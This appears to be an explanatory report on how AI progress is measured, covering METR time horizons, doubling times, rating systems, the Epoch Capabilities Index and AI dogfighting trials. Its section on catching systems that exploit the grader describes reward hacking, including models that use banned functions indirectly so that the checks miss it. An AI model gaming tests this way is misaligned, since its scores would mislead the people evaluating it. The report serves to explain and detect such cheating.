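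*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that in a later comparison using SWE-bench, maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, because of poor code quality or broken project conventions. If they rejected half at every task length, a model would produce acceptable work 50% of the time only on tasks where it passed every test, so its 50% horizon for acceptable work would be far shorter than its 50% horizon for passing tests. However, maintainers also reject human work, as the contractor's score of 0.25 shows, so a fair comparison needs them to grade both without knowing which is which.

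METR's November 2026 update added more tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one of them, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is consistent with the earlier results, but it concerns a different kind of work and doesn't show how much the grading method matters.

### Attempts, budgets and reliability

METR now runs each model six times on every task and uses the average success rate. Counting a task as solved if any run succeeds would give a higher figure. For example, a model with a 25% chance on each independent attempt has an 82% chance of at least one success in six (1 − 0.75⁶).

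Repeated attempts at a task aren't independent, because a model tends to fail the same tasks each time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The same runs would give a score of about two-thirds if one success were enough, but about one-third if every run had to succeed. The higher score is relevant when someone can test several attempts and keep the best, as an engineer can with controllers in a good simulator, and the lower one when every attempt has to work, as when a pilot lands a plane.

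The token budget limits how much a model can read, write and reason during an attempt. If it is too small, the score reflects the budget as much as the model's ability, so METR checks afterwards whether each model had enough. Extra time can also raise scores considerably, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models without letting them write out any reasoning before they answered. Across 43 benchmarks, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly three minutes. That figure can't be compared directly with METR's results, which come from different tasks.

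The required reliability matters even more. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours might have an 80% horizon of only 20 to 30 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could invalidate the result.

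The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends partly on the curve that METR fits to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full, a fivefold gap would shrink to 1.6-fold. Because both horizons come from a single curve with only two adjustable parameters, a model that improves on the tasks it rarely solves can end up with a lower 80% horizon (METR, 2026).

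*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues for a much larger correction in the other direction, because it finds METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. On this view, the horizons apply to a task of typical difficulty for its length, whereas a user faces tasks of varying difficulty. Suppose half of a user's one-hour tasks are easier and half are harder, and a model succeeds on 98% of attempts at the easier ones and 50% at the harder ones. It would succeed about 88% of the time on a task midway between them in difficulty (measured in log-odds), which meets the 80% standard, but its average over all the tasks is 74%, which doesn't. The average is the figure to use when deciding whether to hand over a whole category of work.

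### Catching systems that exploit the grader

A model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. METR checks its runs for reward hacking using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Such a review helps only if the model writes down what it is doing.

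Some cheating still gets past the automatic checks. One RE-Bench task bans certain functions from PyTorch, a machine learning library, but Kwa and colleagues report that models sometimes used them indirectly, in ways the checks couldn't detect. They judged that this had not meaningfully affected their results.

Training can also inflate a model's score, whether or not the developer intends it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell, and that the topic of each task was public. Training on those topics could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are fully public, and excluding them usually makes little difference. For Opus 4.6, however, excluding them cut the 50% horizon by 40%, mainly because the model had done so well on RE-Bench. The model may have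 learned from published material about those tasks, or it may be good at that kind of work.

### What "matches experts" can mean

A claim that a system matches human experts is weakest when the system has only been shown to do as well as one expert, because the result may depend on which expert took part.

Matching the average expert is a better standard, but the average depends on how hard people try. METR paid its contractors to spend up to eight hours on a task, yet their time horizon, calculated in the same way as a model's, was only about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues think this is artificially low because of the pay scheme. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* still uses the contractors' success rates as the standard, and looks for the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than they are. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for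 METR's 50% horizon over the same period. This is weak evidence of faster progress, both because the human failures are in doubt and because the measure depends on where the model's and contractors' success curves cross. When the curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way.

The best expert is a harder standard to meet, and it gets harder as the tester recruits more experts. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of four experts will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Anyone who claims that an AI system beat the best expert should therefore report how many experts took part.

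Finally, a model's score can depend on whether the human expert has AI tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to another set of machine learning tasks, assumes a median AI researcher working without AI help. It notes that people with AI help would finish faster, so the same model would get a shorter horizon.

This standard also rises with each generation of tools. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to speed up a fine-tuning script. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, but it shows why a comparison with AI-assisted experts should name the model they used. An AI system working alone could match these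 experts one year and fall behind them the next because their tools had improved.

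## How scores are turned into a rate of progress

A score against human experts describes one system on one date. To get a rate of progress, researchers put many systems on a common scale and fit a line through the best results over time. Raw benchmark scores make a poor scale because they level off near the maximum and most tests are useful for only a few years. The main alternatives are the time horizon, which measures the tasks a system can complete by how long they take people, ratings from head-to-head contests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

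### Reading a time horizon off a curve

For every task a model attempts, METR has a human time and a record of the model's passes and failures. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to these results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here p is the model's probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human expert. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from 5 to 10 minutes is as big a step as going from 5 to 10 hours.

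Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate, in the form that METR uses:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. If a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.86, its 80% horizon is 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or about 24 minutes. The same curve predicts that the model will succeed 65% of the time on a one-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour one. It also implies a 99% horizon of about 34 seconds, but that figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

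METR fits a separate curve for each model. To get an error range, it repeatedly draws random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve each time, and measures how much the horizon changes. This method, called the bootstrap, shows how much the result depends on which tasks were in the set.

Until METR corrected its measurements on 3 March 2026, its fit also contained a penalty term that should not have been there. The correction probably explains why published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 vary between 12 and 14.5 hours.

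### Doubling time

If a quantity grows exponentially, its doubling time is how long it takes to double. With a doubling time of T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/T) in m months. If the doubling time is 7 months, a one-hour horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/7) in a year, to about 3.3 hours. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), to about 10 hours. After two years, the horizons would be about 11 hours and 100 hours. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so even a modest revision to the doubling time can change a forecast a great deal.

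To estimate the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the date when its developer announced it, and fit a straight line:

$$\ln h = a + b \times \text{date}, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{b}$$

Kwa and colleagues' line rises by about 0.33% a day, a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubles every 204 days. They trust the slope more than any single horizon because an unusually easy sample of tasks would raise the whole line without changing its slope much.

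Errors that affect short and long tasks differently change the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who knows the code, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates are too short, especially for the easy tasks. For example, if models progress from 10-minute tasks to 4-hour tasks, but the 10-minute tasks are labelled as taking 2 minutes, the horizon appears to double 6.9 times instead of 4.6, and the estimated doubling time is a third too short.

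The straight line is also an assumption. METR compared it with linear growth and with hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted much better for models released between 2019 and March 2025. METR did not use an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of an S-curve also looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The good fit so far is therefore weak evidence of when growth might slow.

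### METR's estimates from 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizons in Kwa and colleagues' paper range from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. o3 was well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), which suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024.

In January 2026 METR replaced its task set with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and it more than doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It also moved to different software for running the tests. METR published these doubling times for the two versions, with 95% intervals where it had them:

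| Models included | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure uses the old measurements for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest.

The start date affects the result more than the task set does. On the original tasks, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109. Changing the tasks then cuts it from 109 days to 89. A headline that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to three therefore reflects both a faster recent trend and a change of tasks.

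The new tasks made the trend line steeper. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The new software made less difference, although GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new.

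Estimates from short periods are much less stable. According to akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*, METR's estimate for models since 2023 had fallen to 122.6 days by late February, with an interval of 99.6 to 149.1. The newsletter's own calculation gave 100 days for record-setting models since 2024, but only 45.5 days for the latest six months. Few models set a record in any six months, so one unusually good release can produce a figure that low.

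The next big revision came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published results from a larger set of tasks, including more open-ended ones and some that should take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between METR's January figures for models since 2024 and since 2023, so the November result looks more like a continuation of the recent trend than a new acceleration.

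The length of the horizon also fits. It was 12 hours in February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 46 hours seven months later. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September, and a working week is about 40 hours. The match is only rough because the two figures come from different task sets.

Forecasts based on the older doubling time now look too slow. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was real, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The frontier apparently reached 40 hours months early. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to predict a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from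 40 hours in September 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the horizon to 167 hours in spring 2027.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. The November figure shows no clear slowdown so far.

The 3.6-month figure describes work that METR can time and score. Models fell short on two of the update's judgement tasks, designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, but these results don't yet give a rate of progress. After a first score of zero, as on the evaluation designs, models might succeed next year or in ten years. To measure a trend, METR would have to repeat the tasks with later models, and some of those models would have to succeed. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed more creative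 evaluations like these but said that much more work was needed.

### How saturation widens the error range

A 50% horizon is easiest to measure when the test has many tasks on both sides of it. As models improve, fewer of the tasks are too hard for them, and the position of the 50% point depends on a handful of failures. METR's estimates show the effect:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
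|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

The task set had 19 software engineering tasks that should take people more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. When a bootstrap sample leaves out several of the tasks that the model fails, few failures remain to keep the curve from crossing 50% at a very long duration. When a sample leaves out some successes, the shorter tasks still keep the estimate from falling very far. The upper limit is therefore 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower limit is less than half of it.

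The interval is so wide that comparing two successive models is nearly useless. Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5, and the horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, which implies a doubling time of two months. But even if the 5 hours were exact, the interval for Opus 4.6 would allow a doubling time anywhere from three weeks to two and a half years. The two models share some of this error, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller, but one pair of releases is still poor evidence of a change in pace.

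Adding longer tasks reduces the uncertainty in the estimates. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the original task set, and 2.3 times with the new set, Time Horizon 1.1. But by early May 2026, little more than three months after introducing the new set, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Ratings from head-to-head contests

A time horizon requires tasks with a meaningful human duration, and some expert work has none. The length of a dogfight says little about how hard it was to win. For contests, researchers can instead calculate ratings from who beats whom. In the Elo system, if A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, the probability that A wins is

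$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_B - S_A)/400}}$$

The odds of a win, meaning the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, are therefore

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = 10^{(S_A - S_B)/400}$$

With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is 1, so the odds are ten to one and A should win 91% of games. With a lead of 800 points, the odds are a hundred to one. On GDPval-AA in November, the top model was 266 points above the DeepSeek model that anchors the scale, so it should win about 82% of comparisons between the two.

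The odds double with every 120 points, so a rating trend can be expressed as a doubling time. If the best system gains 240 points a year, its odds against any fixed opponent double every six months.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that ratings measure the chance of winning in a consistent unit, since a 100-point gain should improve the odds by the same factor against every opponent. This fails if A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, as can happen when tactics matter. Even when it holds, a rating measures the chance of winning, not how much better the winner is. Lewis gives the example of two job applicants, one 10% more productive than the other. An employer who can detect a 1% difference will choose the better applicant nearly every time, so their ratings will be far apart. If the employer can only detect differences of 50%, the same two applicants will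 have similar ratings.

Similarly, if an AI benchmark gets a more discerning judge, the ratings can spread out and make progress seem faster, even if the systems are the same.

Estimating a rating gap also requires the stronger side to lose sometimes. After a 5–0 result, like the one in the AlphaDogfight Trials, no finite gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes five straight wins more likely. The result can still set a lower limit. If the fights were independent, the winner's chance in each was at least 0.05^(1/5), or 55%, with 95% confidence, which corresponds to a lead of only 34 points.

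### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, tries to connect benchmarks that come and go. It estimates how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, using the equation

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's discrimination, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α_b is 1, a score of 88% puts a model's capability 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and a score of 27% puts it 1 unit below, so two models with these scores are 3 units apart.

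Epoch AI then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but they can still be compared through other models and tests. For example, if one model took both an old test and a new one, its two scores help to show how much harder the new test is. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR measures the difficulty of a task by timing people. Epoch AI infers it from the scores of AI systems, so the ECI needs no human baseline.

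Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the equation's predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling all of these values and halving every α. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so a model at 150 is not twice as capable as one at 75, and progress on the ECI is measured in points per year rather than as a doubling time.

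Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year. A year at the newer pace covers 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

These figures cover overlapping periods, although they are often read as "before" and "after". The slower line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, five months after the faster reasoning-model line begins in September 2024. The faster line starts almost 5 points above the slower one, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The change therefore included a sudden gain as well as faster progress.

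An earlier analysis by Epoch AI looked for the date at which the trend changed, instead of sorting the models by type. It found that the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. All three estimates show that progress sped up that year, but they differ on when and by how much.

Forecasts from the index have wide error ranges as well. Using data up to mid-August 2026, the trend line for reasoning models gave 168.8 points for early December, with a 90% range of 165.2 to 175.0 for the next record model, equal to about eight months of progress at the current rate. Past scores also change whenever Epoch AI adds results, because it re-estimates everything together. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, scored 154.0 in the earlier analysis but 153.1 in September.

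### Lewis's objection about units

The ECI shows steady progress since late 2024, while the time horizon shows explosive growth over the same period. Gregory Lewis argues that neither picture is the true one, because nobody has a scale of AI capability with equal units. A scale can show how fast something is growing only if each unit represents the same amount, as each degree Celsius does. It can show that something has doubled only if it also has a true zero. Benchmark scores usually rank models correctly, but someone who answers six questions correctly on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who answers four.

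A time horizon has a true zero and equal units, but they are units of human time. Lewis compares Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizons are 293 and 719 minutes. If each extra minute meant the same gain in capability, the 426-minute difference would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Other models give equally strange results, because in exponential growth the gain over any period longer than the doubling time exceeds all the growth before it.

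Lewis suspects that the exponential trend comes from how long people take to do the tasks. A moderately harder task may take somebody ten times as long, and a task well beyond their training may take weeks of study, so steady improvement by AI would appear as exponential growth in human time. METR's data are consistent with this. The share of METR's tasks that a model solves rises almost linearly with the logarithm of its horizon, by about 6 percentage points per doubling, so the same results can be plotted as either steady or exponential growth.

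The size of an ECI unit depends on the curve used to fit the scores. The logistic curve makes the step from 27% to 50% equal to one unit, but other curves would make it larger or smaller. Lewis reports that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fits the scores about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The ECI also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. People design new benchmarks around what current models can nearly do, so the benchmarks used to measure progress change as the models improve.

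The best reply is that many uses of these scales don't need equal units of capability. Someone who wants to know when AI could do week-long software tasks can work directly in human hours. Redrawing the chart on another scale moves the curve and the target together, so they still cross on the same date. Forecasting a future date also requires assuming that the trend will stay straight on some scale, and it has been fairly straight on a logarithmic scale of human time since 2019. Lewis answers that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that reaching the target on the test reflects the ability people care about. This criticism is fair, but it concerns whether test results carry over to real work, not the choice of units.

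Several kinds of claim therefore hold despite the objection. The order of two models holds if the gap between them is larger than the measurement error. The date when the frontier passed a given level also holds, as does the lag between two companies when it is measured in months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has an ECI of 157.3, a level the frontier first passed in early March with GPT-5.4 Pro. Kimi K3 was thus a little over four months behind, however the scale is stretched. The doubling time also holds as a statement about human hours on METR's tasks.

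Lewis accepts that people can often tell a big gap from a small one without a precise scale. But a claim such as "AI capability is growing exponentially" or "this release was twice as big a step as the last one" is not justified unless the person making it names the scale and explains why its units should matter.

The acceleration of 2024 is harder to judge. Smoothly stretching a scale can gradually bend a line, but it can't create a sudden break, because it changes the slopes just before and just after any point by the same factor. An artificial break requires a sudden change in the scale, and Lewis thinks there may have been one in both measures. Many new benchmarks on mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared in 2024, around the same time as reasoning models, and benchmarks released from then on separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones.

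METR's scale also combines two kinds of task. The shortest tasks are single steps, while most of the longer ones come from HCAST and involve many steps. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, raising its success rate per step from 95% to 97% raises its success rate for the whole task from 36% to 54%. An improvement that barely shows on the short tasks is then large on the long ones, so steady progress would seem to speed up as models moved from one group to the other. Lewis finds the bend at a score of about 25%, where this change of tasks occurs.

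Lewis says this evidence is far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may be sharper and progress may also have sped up, in which case the ECI's equation could have accounted for the difference correctly. WeirdML, a benchmark of machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration, as Lewis's explanation would predict, but it is only one benchmark. Retesting models from before and after 2024 on one unchanged set of multi-step tasks would be better evidence, if the older models could solve enough of the tasks to give a measurable slope.

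Claims of a more recent acceleration have the same weakness. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's own index, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This factor compares rates of increase at different levels of the index, so it is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress at both levels. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning about causes because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

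## Air combat in simulators and in flight

The evidence on AI in air combat consists of one well-documented contest from 2020, a series of flight tests with few published scores, and many simulator studies that each use their own rules. This makes progress hard to measure, even though every fight has an opponent and most have a winner, which is all that a rating needs.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

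DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI agents could learn to dogfight (fight another aircraft at close range). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and organised the events (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). DARPA chose eight teams, one from the Georgia Tech Research Institute and seven from companies: Lockheed Martin, Heron Systems, PhysicsAI, Aurora Flight Systems, SoarTech, EpiSci and Perspecta Labs. The teams' agents fought APL's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, then one another in May 2020. The finals took place on 18–20 August 2020.

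The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves. DARPA (2019) had announced a publicly available model of the F-15C, but the teams flew an F-16. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), who worked on Lockheed Martin's second-placed agent, describe the rules in detail in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. An agent set the throttle, rudder, ailerons and elevators fifty times per simulated second. It received the position, speed, orientation and health of both aircraft, as well as its own fuel level, all without sensor noise.

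Guns were the only weapon, and the simulator did not model bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow 2° cone extending from the aircraft's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

An aircraft therefore did damage four times as fast from 1,000 feet away as from 2,500. An agent won when its opponent's health reached zero, either from gun damage or because the opponent dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If neither side had won after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

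On the first day of the finals, the eight agents fought APL's agents, which ranged from one that flew straight and level to one trained by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. On the second day they fought one another in matches of up to 20 fights, with starting positions ranging from offensive to defensive. The top four then met in a knockout, with 20 fights per match from neutral positions. Heron Systems beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 to 2, and Heron beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 to 4.

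If each kill decided one fight, the odds were four to one in Heron's favour against Lockheed Martin, a lead of about 240 rating points. With only 20 fights, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 45 to 490 points, but the result still measures the gap between two agents under fixed rules.

### What the 5–0 result showed

Heron's agent then fought an Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. He wore a virtual reality headset with a display designed to give him the same information as the agent. The five fights started from neutral positions at different altitudes. Pressman reported in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (2020) that the agent won all five in under two minutes.

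Five straight wins are weak evidence of the size of the agent's lead, and they could not separate the best agents either. According to Pope and colleagues, Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0. Heron's agent had beaten Lockheed Martin's 16 to 4 when the two finalists met, but both had a perfect score against a human expert, so a match against one pilot was already saturated as a way of ranking agents the first time anyone held one.

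The fights were probably not independent, because Banger may still have been learning. He survived the opening passes only in the fifth fight, after changing his approach, so a longer series might have been closer. The agents had practised far more than he had. Parts of Lockheed Martin's agent trained for up to a month, and the agent faced 30 different opponents as well as copies of itself.

DeMay and colleagues conclude that AI agents could surpass human experts. That is true of the game the agents played, but its conditions favoured them. Heron's agent won largely through very accurate aim, which is much easier when the agent receives the target's exact position 50 times a second. In a real aircraft this information comes from sensors and the pilot's eyes, with errors and gaps, and DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the game's unrealistic features. The rules also left out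 missiles, radar and other aircraft. The simulation did help the pilot in one way, because he stayed on the ground and did not feel the 9 g that the simulated jets pulled. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme at DARPA, told the audience that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers".

Pope and colleagues have better evidence about the rate of progress. They tested 13 successive versions of their agent against the same three opponents, with 100 fights against each. The first version won 157 of its 300 fights and lost 105, while the version they entered in the finals won 191 and lost 57. Excluding draws, that is a gain of about 140 rating points within a one-year programme. Some of the gain may be luck, because the team entered the version that did best on this test, and the next version did much worse.

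The first version beat a copy of itself by 58 to 18, although identical agents should come out about even. The test apparently favoured the agent under evaluation. A constant advantage would largely cancel out in comparisons between versions, but it would inflate every win rate.

The team also found that an agent could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose the same fight on another. The same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by around a millionth, and at 50 decisions a second these differences built up. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training. Rerunning an old agent on new hardware to compare it with a new one could cause the same problem.

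### From the simulator to real aircraft

The Trials were a prelude to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which moved AI agents from simulators into a real fighter. Sweden began its own tests in 2025.

| Date | Aircraft flown by AI | Opponent or target | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | X-62A, a modified F-16 | Simulated aircraft | No score |
| September 2023 | X-62A | Piloted F-16 | Winner withheld |
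| May–June 2025 | Gripen E | Piloted Gripen | No score |
| April 2026 | X-62A | T-38 jet | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
| June 2026 | F-16 with the VENOM kit | None reported | No score |
| Reported November 2026 | Gripen E | None reported | No score |

In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL each flew an agent on the X-62A with simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). A safety pilot was on board. The flights had no major problems, but some results differed from those in simulation.

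The first dogfights between the AI-flown X-62A and a piloted F-16 took place in September 2023. The jets flew at up to 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other, and the two pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024). Officials said the AI agents had performed well but withheld the win–loss figures for "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). ACE's manager, Ryan Hefron, said the main purpose was to find a safe way to test AI agents in air combat.

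Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Air Force's test pilot school, said that to be trusted, an agent must achieve the aims of the fight while following the safety and ethical norms that human pilots learn. This standard resembles a hard check in a benchmark, since an agent that wins by breaking the norms has failed. It would be useful to publish the share of fights in which an agent followed the norms, which is probably less sensitive than its win rate.

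Even with the scores, the flights would be hard to interpret because the software kept changing. The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Engineers uploaded changes while the jet waited to take off, and the crew switched between versions of an agent in the air. This is a good way to improve an agent quickly, but it means the 21 flights did not all test the same system.

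The flights continued in 2024, as DARPA's *ACE* page notes. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May an AI-controlled F-16 carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a piloted jet. His presence was a sign of the Air Force's confidence, but the flight added no measurements of performance to the record.

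The Swedish tests moved to combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft find each other with sensors and fire missiles from far away. An agent in this kind of combat has to act on incomplete information, which it did not have to do under the AlphaDogfight rules. Helsing (2025), a European defence company, announced that its agent Centaur had flown a Saab Gripen E on 28 May and 3 June 2025 against a Gripen with a human pilot. Centaur told the pilot on board its own aircraft when to fire. Breaking Defense reported that Centaur tracked a real Gripen D with the help of sensor data in the last of three flights. Airframer reported that the testers varied the speeds, angles and starting positions in that flight.

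Varying the conditions makes a test more informative, but outsiders benefit only if they can see the results. Helsing says that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" but gives no score or human baseline. In November 2026, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that Saab had flown its own agents beyond visual range on the Gripen E, but it also gave no score.

In tests of the X-62A in April 2026, AI agents used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026) in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. The target was a T-38, as Ryan notes in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026). Without the number of attempts and a definition of a successful intercept, we can't calculate a success rate from this count.

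On 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 fitted with VENOM, a kit that lets a pilot switch between human and AI control. Photographs of the testing are dated June. The X-62A is a one-off research aircraft, whereas VENOM works on standard F-16s without changes to their core software. VENOM mainly increases testing capacity, since several aircraft can now carry agents.

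DARPA will use the VENOM jets in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which aims at combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. By September, mock dogfights between AI-enabled aircraft had become routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

### How agents compare in research simulators

University researchers cannot fly F-16s, so they compare agents in simulators. Interest in this work has grown quickly. For *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) searched Google Scholar for titles containing both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat", and found 3 from 2017, 48 from 2023 and 38 from 2024. These counts measure research effort, and the survey describes the literature as fragmented.

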